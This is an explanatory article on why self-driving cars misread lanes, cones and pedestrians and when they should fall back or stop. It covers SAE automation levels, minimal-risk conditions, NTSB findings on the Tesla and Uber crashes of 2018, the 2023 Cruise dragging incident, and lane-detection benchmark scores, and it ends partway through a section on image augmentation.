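# Why self-driving cars misread lanes and objects, and when they should stop

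## How a self-driving car follows a lane, recognises objects and falls back when it cannot

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. The software steers, brakes and accelerates according to what the car's sensors detect. Some of these cars still need a person behind the wheel to watch the road, while others, such as robotaxis, carry passengers without a driver. Both kinds handle ordinary roads well but have trouble with edge cases, which are rare scenes that the system's designers did not plan for or did not train it on well enough.

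A road crew closing the right-hand lane of a freeway for the night may set out a slanting row of cones and an arrow board but leave the white lines in place, because the lane will reopen in the morning. The lines then run straight through the cones and into the work site. Most human drivers see at once that they should follow the cones, not the paint. A self-driving car may follow the paint, and self-driving cars have entered real freeway closures. Why does a car misread a road that its sensors detect perfectly well? How could its software recognise, in the few seconds before the cones, that its usual method has stopped working? If it can, should the car stop, when a stationary car on a freeway is also a danger?

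### From sensors to steering

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the terms that most engineers and regulators use. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. It excludes choosing the destination and route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, adds that steering to stay in a lane happens over milliseconds, while choosing a lane or judging a gap happens over seconds.

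The traditional design handles these subtasks in sequence. Perception uses sensor data to identify lanes, objects and free space. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that avoid those positions, obey the traffic rules and make progress. Control converts the path into steering angles and brake pressure.

Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, told Tech Brew that perception tends to rely on sensors (cameras, radar and lidar) and high-definition maps, and that anything that confounds these is a problem. Cars combine the sensors because they fail in different ways. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, so the car can read signs and lane paint and tell an orange cone from a grey post. They do not measure distance directly, and darkness, low sun or a dirty lens spoils the image. Radar measures distance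 and closing speed from radio echoes, even in rain and fog, but its picture is coarse, and a stopped car can be hard to separate from a guard rail or an overhead sign. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a precise three-dimensional cloud of points, day or night, but heavy rain, spray and fog scatter the pulses, and it does not detect colour.

A stored map records the positions of lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights, including those beyond the sensors' range. It shows the road as it was at the last survey. If a lane has been closed since then, the map and the painted markings may both still show it as open.

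Lane-keeping means estimating where the lane runs and steering to stay in it. In a common version, the software picks out the points that belong to a lane marking, projects them onto the road surface and fits a curve:

y(x) = y₀ + θx + ½κx²

Here x is the distance ahead of the car and y is the sideways distance to the marking. The term y₀ is that distance at the car itself, θ is the angle between the car's heading and the lane, and κ is the lane's curvature. The centre of the lane lies midway between the left and right curves, and the controller steers to bring both the car's offset from that centre and the angle θ towards zero. The software can also check how closely the points fit the curve, which gives a measure of confidence. In the coned-off lane the fit is very close and the software measures the paint correctly, so high confidence in the measurement is justified. The error lies in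 assuming that the paint marks where cars may go.

Object recognition can fail in a similar way. A neural network trained on many labelled examples draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a score, such as "cone, 0.9". But crews on fast roads place cones many metres apart, and software that only avoids objects will find plenty of room to drive between them. To recognise that the lane is closed, the software must interpret the whole row and the arrow board together as a message from the road crew, which is harder than recognising the cones. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, said in Tech Brew that general vision software copes fairly well with strange-looking things, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but does worse when a scene calls for reasoning about what people are doing.

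In a simple pipeline, each stage works from the output of the stage before it. If perception wrongly identifies a lane closed for roadworks as open, planning and control will steer the car smoothly along the centre of that lane and into the work site.

Newer end-to-end systems merge these steps into a single AI model that does everything from perception to decision-making. Japan's delegation described them in an October 2026 paper for the United Nations working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Such a model can respond more flexibly and depends less on detailed maps, but Japan noted that it is hard to see how the model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident.

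The case for merging the chain into a single model rests on the long tail, the many kinds of scene that are each rare but together common. Olson argues that no company can collect them all in advance because new ones keep appearing, so a car has to reason through unfamiliar scenes, as a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons can. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, expects end-to-end models to supply more of that reasoning. These are expectations from people in and around the industry, not measurements. Merging can also make errors harder to catch during the drive. A chain contains an explicit lane estimate, which a runtime monitor (software that checks whether perception or planning can still be trusted) can compare with the position of the cones. A single model need not produce such an estimate, although some designs keep one for this purpose.

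### Who has to act when the system fails

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated limits, with no human watching the road. The two can share sensors and much of the same software, but they differ in who must act when something goes wrong. SAE International bases its levels of driving automation on that difference.

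At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The human does the rest and supervises throughout. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but in common use the term covers both levels. Automated driving systems begin at Level 3. A Level 3 system might drive in freeway traffic jams, but it relies on a person in the car who is ready to take over on request, and it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 system has to do the same, but has no limits on where and when it can drive.

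A Level 2 car approaching the cones relies entirely on its driver, who should already have steered left. A Level 3 car that detects the problem can hand control to its driver if the cones are far enough away. A Level 4 car has no one to hand control to. SAE bases these roles on the car's design rather than on what people actually do, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver.

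### Design limits and the fallback

Each system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of this domain. The system must recognise the relevant conditions, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, type of road and lane markings. It must also anticipate leaving its domain, and stop when it reaches the boundary.

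The fallback takes over when the normal driving method can no longer be used. SAE International names two triggers: a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably, and an exit from the operational design domain. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, lists the same two.

The coned-off lane is not clearly a failure or an exit from the car's operating domain, because every sensor works, the night is dry, and the road is a marked freeway inside the mapped area. A manufacturer could exclude work zones from the domain, but this would not help much, because the car would still have to recognise a work zone to detect that it had reached the domain's edge. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes electrical and electronic failures from "functional insufficiencies",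 the category this scene belongs to. In a functional insufficiency, either the specification left something out or the system lacks the technical capability for the domain it is supposed to cover. The industry has a separate safety standard for each category, ISO 26262 for failures and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Self-tests can find a failure such as a dead radar, but they will not reveal that the system has mistaken a closed lane for an open one.

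When an automated driving system falls back without human help, it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which takes the car from normal operation to a minimal-risk condition. This condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how the stop depends on the circumstances. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop where it is.

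The European Commission asks for a full standstill "in the safest possible place", with braking that aims to stay within 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. The car may drive off again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone. Because braking is limited, the car has to detect problems early. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, that is 30²/(2 × 4), or about 113 metres, and stopping takes 7.5 seconds. Each second the software takes to confirm a problem before braking adds another 30 metres.

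### Does a stop in a live lane count?

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that J3016's definition of the minimal-risk condition is ambiguous on the most important point, which is whether a car stopped in an active traffic lane can qualify. The standard allows the stopped state to vary with the kind of failure and the operating conditions, and a stop in the current travel path can count. Smith objects that this lowers the bar to whatever the particular system can manage.

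Smith proposes splitting the term "minimal-risk condition" in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the vehicle and the surroundings. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same holds when a blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer disables critical sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, because the car can still drive and a shoulder is available. In Smith's terms, the automated driving system has failed,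 though not necessarily through anyone's negligence.

Smith argues that without the split, no system would count as Level 3. A Level 4 system reliably reaches a minimal-risk condition with no human help. If any stop counted as that condition, a Level 3 system that simply brakes to a halt when its human does not respond would be Level 4 as well. SAE International's notes support this argument. They describe Level 3 features that can reach a minimal-risk condition when there is a clear shoulder but not when there is none, which makes sense only if stopping in the lane does not qualify. Smith concedes that the remedy has a weakness, because it requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the car, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator belongs on.

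International rules do not settle how or where a self-driving car should stop. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them is still a draft, and the United Nations (2026) announced on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. According to the summary of the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should do so or where it should end up. Possible outcomes include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE International, in its comment *ADS* (2026), pointed out that the text does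 not define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report a stop in one.

### What the car can do instead of driving on

A self-driving car can respond in several ways short of stopping. The responses below run roughly from the least disruptive to an immediate stop. Standards divide the stopping manoeuvres into finer categories.

1. Slow down. Lower speed gives the sensors more time and shortens the braking distance. At half the speed, the 113 metres above become 28. Slowing does nothing to correct a wrong lane estimate, and a car that crawls along a freeway creates a hazard for the traffic behind it.
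2. Change lane. In front of the cones this is the right answer, and the trip simply continues. It requires the software to have understood that the lane is closed, and to find a gap in the next one.
3. Ask for help. In a Level 3 car the request goes to the person on board. In a driverless car it goes to remote assistance, staff elsewhere who answer questions or suggest a path, usually without steering. A British paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises keeps this apart from remote driving, in which the distant person takes over the driving task itself. Help takes time to arrive: in ten seconds a car at 108 km/h covers 300 metres, so the car may have to slow or stop while it waits.
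4. Pull over. The car leaves the stream of traffic and stops on a shoulder, at an exit or in a parking space.
5. Stop in lane. The car brakes along its current path and switches on its hazard lights.

Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place than stopping in lane, but it requires more perception. The software has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and cross to it safely, perhaps using the same lane estimate that has just proved wrong. Stopping in lane requires the least perception, so it remains available when almost everything else has failed. SAE International also provides for a "failure mitigation strategy", a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path when the driving system has failed completely.

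### Missed hazards and false stops

A rule for when to fall back can err in two directions. A missed hazard is a scene that the car cannot handle but drives into, without noticing or without stopping. A false stop is a stop made although the car could have driven on safely. Suppose that the software sums up its doubts in a single number s, the estimated danger, and gives up driving whenever s rises above a safe-stop threshold t. Then:

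missed-hazard rate = P(s ≤ t, given that the car cannot handle the scene)

false-stop rate = P(s > t, given that the car can handle the scene)

Lowering the threshold t reduces missed hazards but adds false stops, and raising it does the reverse. A car with a low enough threshold would stop for the closed lane, but it might also stop for a single cone left on the verge. To reduce both errors at once, engineers have to improve how well s separates scenes that require a stop from those that don't.

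Because dangerous scenes are rare, even an accurate monitor can cause many more false stops than warranted ones. In an invented example, a car meets a million scenes, 100 of which it cannot handle, and its monitor judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. The monitor catches 99 of the 100 and misses one. It also stops the car in 1 per cent of the other 999,900 scenes, which makes 9,999 false stops, or about a hundred for every warranted one. The same imbalance appears whenever the scenes to be caught are much rarer than the monitor's false alarms.

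Nolte and colleagues observe that overly cautious behaviour sacrifices mobility, so a useful car must carry some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied. How much is acceptable depends on the standard used. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level, for occupants and other road users together, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That measure covers collisions caused by false stops as well as those caused by missed hazards, but not the time that passengers and other drivers lose when a car stops needlessly.

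## What three crash investigations found

Most misread scenes leave no record that outsiders can examine, but after a serious crash, investigators can use the car's logs to work out what its software detected and did, sometimes to a tenth of a second. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla using driver assistance steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier without alerting its driver. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her, but had no automatic fallback to brake hard. In San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car carried out a fallback after a collision and dragged a woman along the road while doing so.

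The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reported on the first two crashes. The public evidence on the third crash, in San Francisco, comes mainly from reviews that Cruise paid for and from the company's recall filing.

### Mountain View, 2018: steering into the gap between two lanes

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. Autopilot's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, while its Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work, was in the second lane from the left. Just ahead, the leftmost lane branched off towards State Route 85.

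These two lanes were separated by a gore, a long triangle of pavement that cars should not enter. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the gore was 192 metres long and about 5 metres wide at its far end, where a concrete barrier began. It had a white line on each side and no stripes inside, so it looked much like a lane. The left line was easy to see, but the right line, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore.

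Ten seconds before the crash, the Tesla was travelling at about 105 km/h, about 25 metres behind another car. At 5.9 seconds and 171 metres before impact, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. Two seconds later the Tesla was inside the gore, roughly midway between its two lines and steering almost straight ahead. The car in front had stayed in the proper lane, so the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards its set speed of 121 km/h (75 mph). The Tesla hit the end of the barrier at 114 km/h (71 mph), and the driver died in hospital.

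The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. Tesla's engineers suspected that it had briefly lost its estimate of the lane line, or had picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The second explanation would account for the turn, because the software steers for the lane centre, which moves left if the software swaps the faint left line for a brighter one further left. The sun was shining towards the camera, but investigators who drove the route at the same time of day found only minor glare and could see the lines. The agency attributed the error to the limits of Tesla's vision software.

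Nothing warned the driver during those six seconds. Autosteer monitored his attention through the slight turning force his hands put on the wheel, and on this kind of road, behind another car, it waited three minutes before its first alert. It had issued two visual alerts and one audible warning earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes. It detected no hands on the wheel for 43 per cent of the final minute. The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not react either, because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not the end of a barrier.

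The driver did not brake or steer. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with play. Four days earlier he had written to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB found two earlier swerves to the left in the car's logs, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same gore. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected what looks like the same error within two seconds.

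The car's software was also out of date. Nine days before the crash, Tesla had released an update designed to improve recognition of faded lane markings, among other things. Tesla tried to send the update to this car 13 times, but every attempt failed because of poor connectivity.

Tesla released a further update in June 2018. Autosteer now immediately alerts a driver whose hands are off the wheel when it detects an unusual lane line, or when it finds no valid lane and has no car ahead to follow. The update also added a warning and active braking for certain unidentified objects in the car's path, up to 2.5 seconds before impact. At that point the Mountain View car was about 75 metres from the barrier, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 50 metres. But this assumes the software would have identified the barrier as an obstacle in time. The lane alert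 has a similar weakness, because software that mistakes a gore for a lane has found two apparently valid lines. The NTSB considered it unknown whether the new lane software and alerts would have prevented the crash.

California repainted the lines and, in July 2018, added chevrons inside the gore. Tesla told investigators that chevrons would not have changed how Autosteer behaved with the software then on the car, though they might help later versions. Measuring how much worn paint matters in general requires controlled tests.

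Tesla had already warned drivers, in the owner's manual and on-screen notices, against using Autosteer where markings were faded or ambiguous, but drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings. The NTSB asked Tesla in 2017 to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. By February 2020 the agency had classified Tesla's response as unacceptable.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing class

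On the evening of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as a Volvo SUV approached at about 71 km/h. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

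| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
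| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but the wrong labels alone do not explain the failure. A tracker can predict that something will cross the road without knowing what it is, provided it knows how the thing has been moving:

predicted position = current position + velocity × time

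To estimate an object's velocity, the software needs at least two positions and the time between them. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore had to rely on assumptions about her new class. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably travel along it. As a result, for several seconds the car repeatedly detected the woman walking towards its lane but predicted that she would not enter it.

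Uber's designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking that person, without changing their classification, for long enough to measure their speed. Yet Uber's training for its operators included jaywalkers. The system reported no sensor or software fault during the trip, so this crash belongs to the category that Nolte and colleagues call functional insufficiencies.

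At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around her, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back from braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the pause began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

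Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It had some reason for caution. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car, although the NTSB did not attribute these crashes to false braking. In effect, Uber had accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false stops, and relied on the operator to catch them.

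The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered. At 5 metres per second cubed, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph). By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at the full 7 metres per second squared would have cut that to about 28 km/h, but immediate braking within the build-up limit would have cut it only to about 56 km/h. Removing the one-second pause would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed the build-up limit or the software had recognised the danger earlier.

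Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a moving dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

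With Volvo's system off and hard braking ruled out, only the operator could prevent the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and up one second before it. The system's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also found that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, a problem that experiments on takeover times measure more directly. Uber made this problem worse about five months before the crash by cutting the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked video from the in-car cameras.

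By the time Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, it had changed most of these features. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, let the system brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the car again carried a second employee.

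In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber's engineers already knew which scene the software had to handle. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the pause. By then, though, it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, where false alarms may be less of a problem than at the earlier limit of 72 km/h.

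### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her and then dragged her about 6 metres. This account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. According to Luu's published notes on the report, the car stopped after hitting her, then drove off again with her underneath. She was seriously injured but survived.

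Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car then hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. Carrier Management (2024) reported that after this impact the car failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

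These errors mattered because the car's fallback depended on how the software classified the crash. Fortune (2023) reported from the recall documents that Cruise had designed the system to pull over after some collisions, to get the car out of traffic and reduce danger and disruption. That is sensible after a minor scrape along the side, but the car should stay still when a person is on the ground in its path. The software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car drove on to find a place to pull over.

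On 7 November 2023, Cruise filed the recall, which covered the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems (Cruise, 2023). The company estimated that all of them had the defect, so the problem was in the design of the fleet's software rather than in one damaged car. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote in an investigation summary that the danger arises when a collision leaves a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car.

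The evidence on the Cruise crash is weaker than for Mountain View or Tempe. Exponent's second-by-second analysis is heavily redacted, and the firm is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise had told regulators, and its report leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. The main finding, that the car misread the collision and pulled over as a result, is still credible because Cruise had little reason to exaggerate a defect in its whole driverless fleet. Outsiders can't check the exact timing or how much each error contributed.

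The NHTSA recorded the remedy as a software update. Cruise had already sent it to its supervised test cars and had to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service. California's motor vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved forward after the impact and dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials, but the internet connection was poor in several meetings and staff did not mention the dragging aloud. General Motors later shut down the company, according to Fortune's *Cruise LLC*.

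### When the fallback relies on the same perception

The Tesla's software did not register an error, so no fallback could start. Uber's software detected the emergency too late and was designed to leave hard braking to a person. Cruise's fallback started automatically and worked as designed, but it relied on an incorrect assessment of the crash, which shows that the perception error that triggers a fallback can also lead it to respond wrongly.

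Cruise's car made two perception errors after the impact. It misidentified the type of collision, which determined whether it would stay put or pull over, and it misjudged the pedestrian's location, which it needed in order to move safely. The car had already stopped in its lane, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed there.

Engineers often count on a second system to catch the failures of the first. The chance that both fail is:

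P(both fail) = P(normal driving fails) × P(fallback fails, given that normal driving has failed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal driving fails in one scene in 10,000 and the fallback fails in one use in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail in one scene in a million. If both rely on the same faulty picture of the road, the fallback might fail in half the scenes where normal driving fails. Both would then fail in one scene in 20,000, which is 50 times as often, even though normal driving fails no more than before. Testing the fallback alone with good sensor data would not reveal the difference.

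One remedy is a fallback with separate perception, such as the Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off. Even a separate system helps only with hazards its designers included. The Tesla's emergency braking shared some sensors with Autopilot but was not part of it, and it still did not respond to the barrier. Another remedy is a fallback that needs very little perception, such as a rule to stay still after any contact with a person or an unidentified object. That rule would have protected the woman in San Francisco, but it would also leave cars blocking lanes after harmless bumps, which is why Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over.

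### From one crash to a rate

Investigating a single crash can show what caused the harm and what would have prevented it. In Mountain View, one factor besides software was a damaged crash cushion at the end of the barrier. A human driver in a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

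The same investigations can't establish how often such chains occur. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash, but one death is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if every run carried the same independent risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend from about one death in 9,000 runs to one in 2 million. An estimate of one in 50,000 is also biased upwards, because people look at this route only because someone died on it. Uber was changing its software during the testing, so the risk may have varied between runs.

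The steering error was not rare for the Tesla driver. The NTSB found the two earlier swerves in just 15 days of morning driving data. Investigators examined those days only because a fatal crash followed, and no one searched other owners' logs for swerves the drivers had corrected in time. The gore was dangerous to human drivers too. In the three years before the crash, vehicles had hit the crash cushion at least five times, once fatally, and California had repaired it more than twice as often as any other left-exit cushion in the district. Comparing Autopilot with human drivers there would require knowing how many passing cars had Autopilot switched on. In 2017 the NTSB asked the NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with such systems in use, and in 2020 it classed the agency's response as unacceptable.

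## Tests of lane-keeping on worn, missing and conflicting road markings

Researchers measure how much worn paint matters by running lane-detection software on thousands of road images, or letting it steer a simulated car, and comparing the results in good and bad conditions. In one widely used test, the best current software scores about 94 out of 100 on ordinary roads and about 55 on roads with no visible lane lines. These scores are only a rough guide to how well the software would steer a car, because it can lose points for errors that hardly affect the steering and lose none for errors that could take the car out of its lane.

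### How software finds a lane

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) sorts lane-detection methods into four families: segmentation, row-by-row classification, curve fitting and anchor-based detection. The families differ mainly in what they assume about the shape of a lane line.

Segmentation scores every pixel in the camera image by how likely it is to belong to a lane line, and a later step joins the high-scoring pixels into lines. It needs more computing power than the other methods but requires the fewest assumptions about how a line bends or where it ends. But nothing in the method rules out other long, narrow marks, such as a tar seam over a repaired crack, which can run along the road for many metres and shine as brightly as paint in low sun.

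Row-by-row classification divides the image into horizontal rows and picks one position in each row for each line. According to Sato and Chen, one such model processes more than 300 images a second, compared with 75 for a segmentation model. The method relies on each line crossing each row only once. That works for a line running away from the car, but on a sharp bend a line may run almost sideways across the image, so one row contains a long stretch of it. *GFSR* (2026), which presents a new lane detector, notes that row-by-row models can also break a line into pieces or miss it when traffic or deep shadow hides part of it.

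Curve fitting estimates the coefficients of a curve directly. It needs little enough computation that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, can run it on hardware like a smartphone's. It assumes that each line is one smooth curve, which is wrong where roadworks shift a lane abruptly to one side. Most lines in the training images are straight, so these models also tend to straighten bends. The effect of a small error grows with distance. In the curve formula given earlier, an error of Δκ in the curvature moves the line by ½Δκx² at distance x, which is 16 times as much at 40 metres as at 10.

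Anchor-based detection starts from a set of straight template lines, picks the best match, and shifts its points sideways to fit the image. It does well on benchmarks but can draw a distant bend as nearly straight. Some other models find points along the lane lines and then group them. They can miss points where paint has worn away, or put points in the wrong group where lines lie close together, as at a merge.

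Newer methods combine images from several cameras into a map of the lanes around the car. *TopoCurve* (2026), which uses six or seven cameras, estimates the centre line of each lane and which lane leads into which, so it can represent a merge explicitly. OpenLane-V2, a benchmark for such maps, labels each lane boundary as solid, dashed or non-visible (*Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping*, 2026), so a model can learn to place a lane that has no paint. The benchmark has no label for a boundary made of cones.

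Worn paint, snow and glare leave all these methods with too little evidence of where the lane is. Old lines beside new ones, and cones across a marked lane, are harder to deal with because the car can clearly detect markings that it should not follow. An old line that a road crew has only partly removed can be as continuous and smooth as its replacement, so assumptions about shape will not distinguish the two.

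### Scores on ordinary and difficult roads

CULane, a benchmark from 2018 that researchers still use, has 34,680 test images sorted by type of scene. People marked the lanes by hand, even where the lines are missing or hidden. To score a model, researchers draw its lines and the human-marked lines as bands 30 pixels wide. A line counts as found if its band and a human-marked band overlap on more than half of the total area they cover. For parallel bands, this allows a sideways shift of less than 10 pixels, since (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5.

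The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported lines that are correct) with recall (the share of real lines that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures below, in per cent, come from *GFSR* and compare its best-scoring version with SCNN, a segmentation model from 2018.

| CULane scene | SCNN (2018) | GFSR (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.3 |
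| Shadow | 66.9 | 83.5 |
| Dazzling light | 58.5 | 76.0 |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.6 |
| Curve | 64.4 | 77.7 |
| No visible line | 43.4 | 55.4 |

Software has improved most in shadow and glare, where the line is present but hard to see. Where no line is visible, none of the models in the comparison scores as high as 57. A model that scores 55 misses almost half the lines, and almost half of those it reports are wrong, if it makes the two kinds of error about equally often.

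Some of that shortfall may come from the labels, since two people could reasonably place an unpainted lane differently. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found labels in other lane datasets that did not follow the true boundary, marked lines where none were visible, or changed from one frame to the next.

Scores also depend heavily on how close a match has to be. If the bands must overlap by 75 per cent, which allows a shift of about 4 pixels, GFSR's overall score drops from 81 to 65. At 90 per cent, which allows about 1.6 pixels, it drops to 25. On curves, the corresponding scores are 78, 50 and 7.

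An overall score is a poor measure of performance on rare scenes. Normal roads make up 27.7 per cent of the CULane test images and roads with no line 11.7 per cent, but curves only 1.2 per cent, or about 400 images, according to *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026). A model could get much worse on curves without its overall score changing noticeably. CULane has no separate category for roadworks or for old lines beside new ones.

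OpenLane, a benchmark of 1,000 driving scenes, measures lanes in metres on the road instead of pixels in the image. The best model in *HSDF-Lane* (2026) scored 67 overall, 74 on curves, 67 at merges and splits, about 60 at night and in extreme weather, and 59 at intersections. But a lane counts as found if three-quarters of its points lie within 1.5 metres of their true position, which is a lot in a lane about 3.6 metres wide. The model's sideways errors were much smaller on average, at 19 centimetres up to 40 metres ahead and 23 centimetres beyond that.

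### Adding shadows, seams and snow to the image

Real night images differ from day images in more than lighting, so a low score on night images does not prove that darkness caused the errors. Researchers can use simulators and image generators to change one condition while keeping the road the same.

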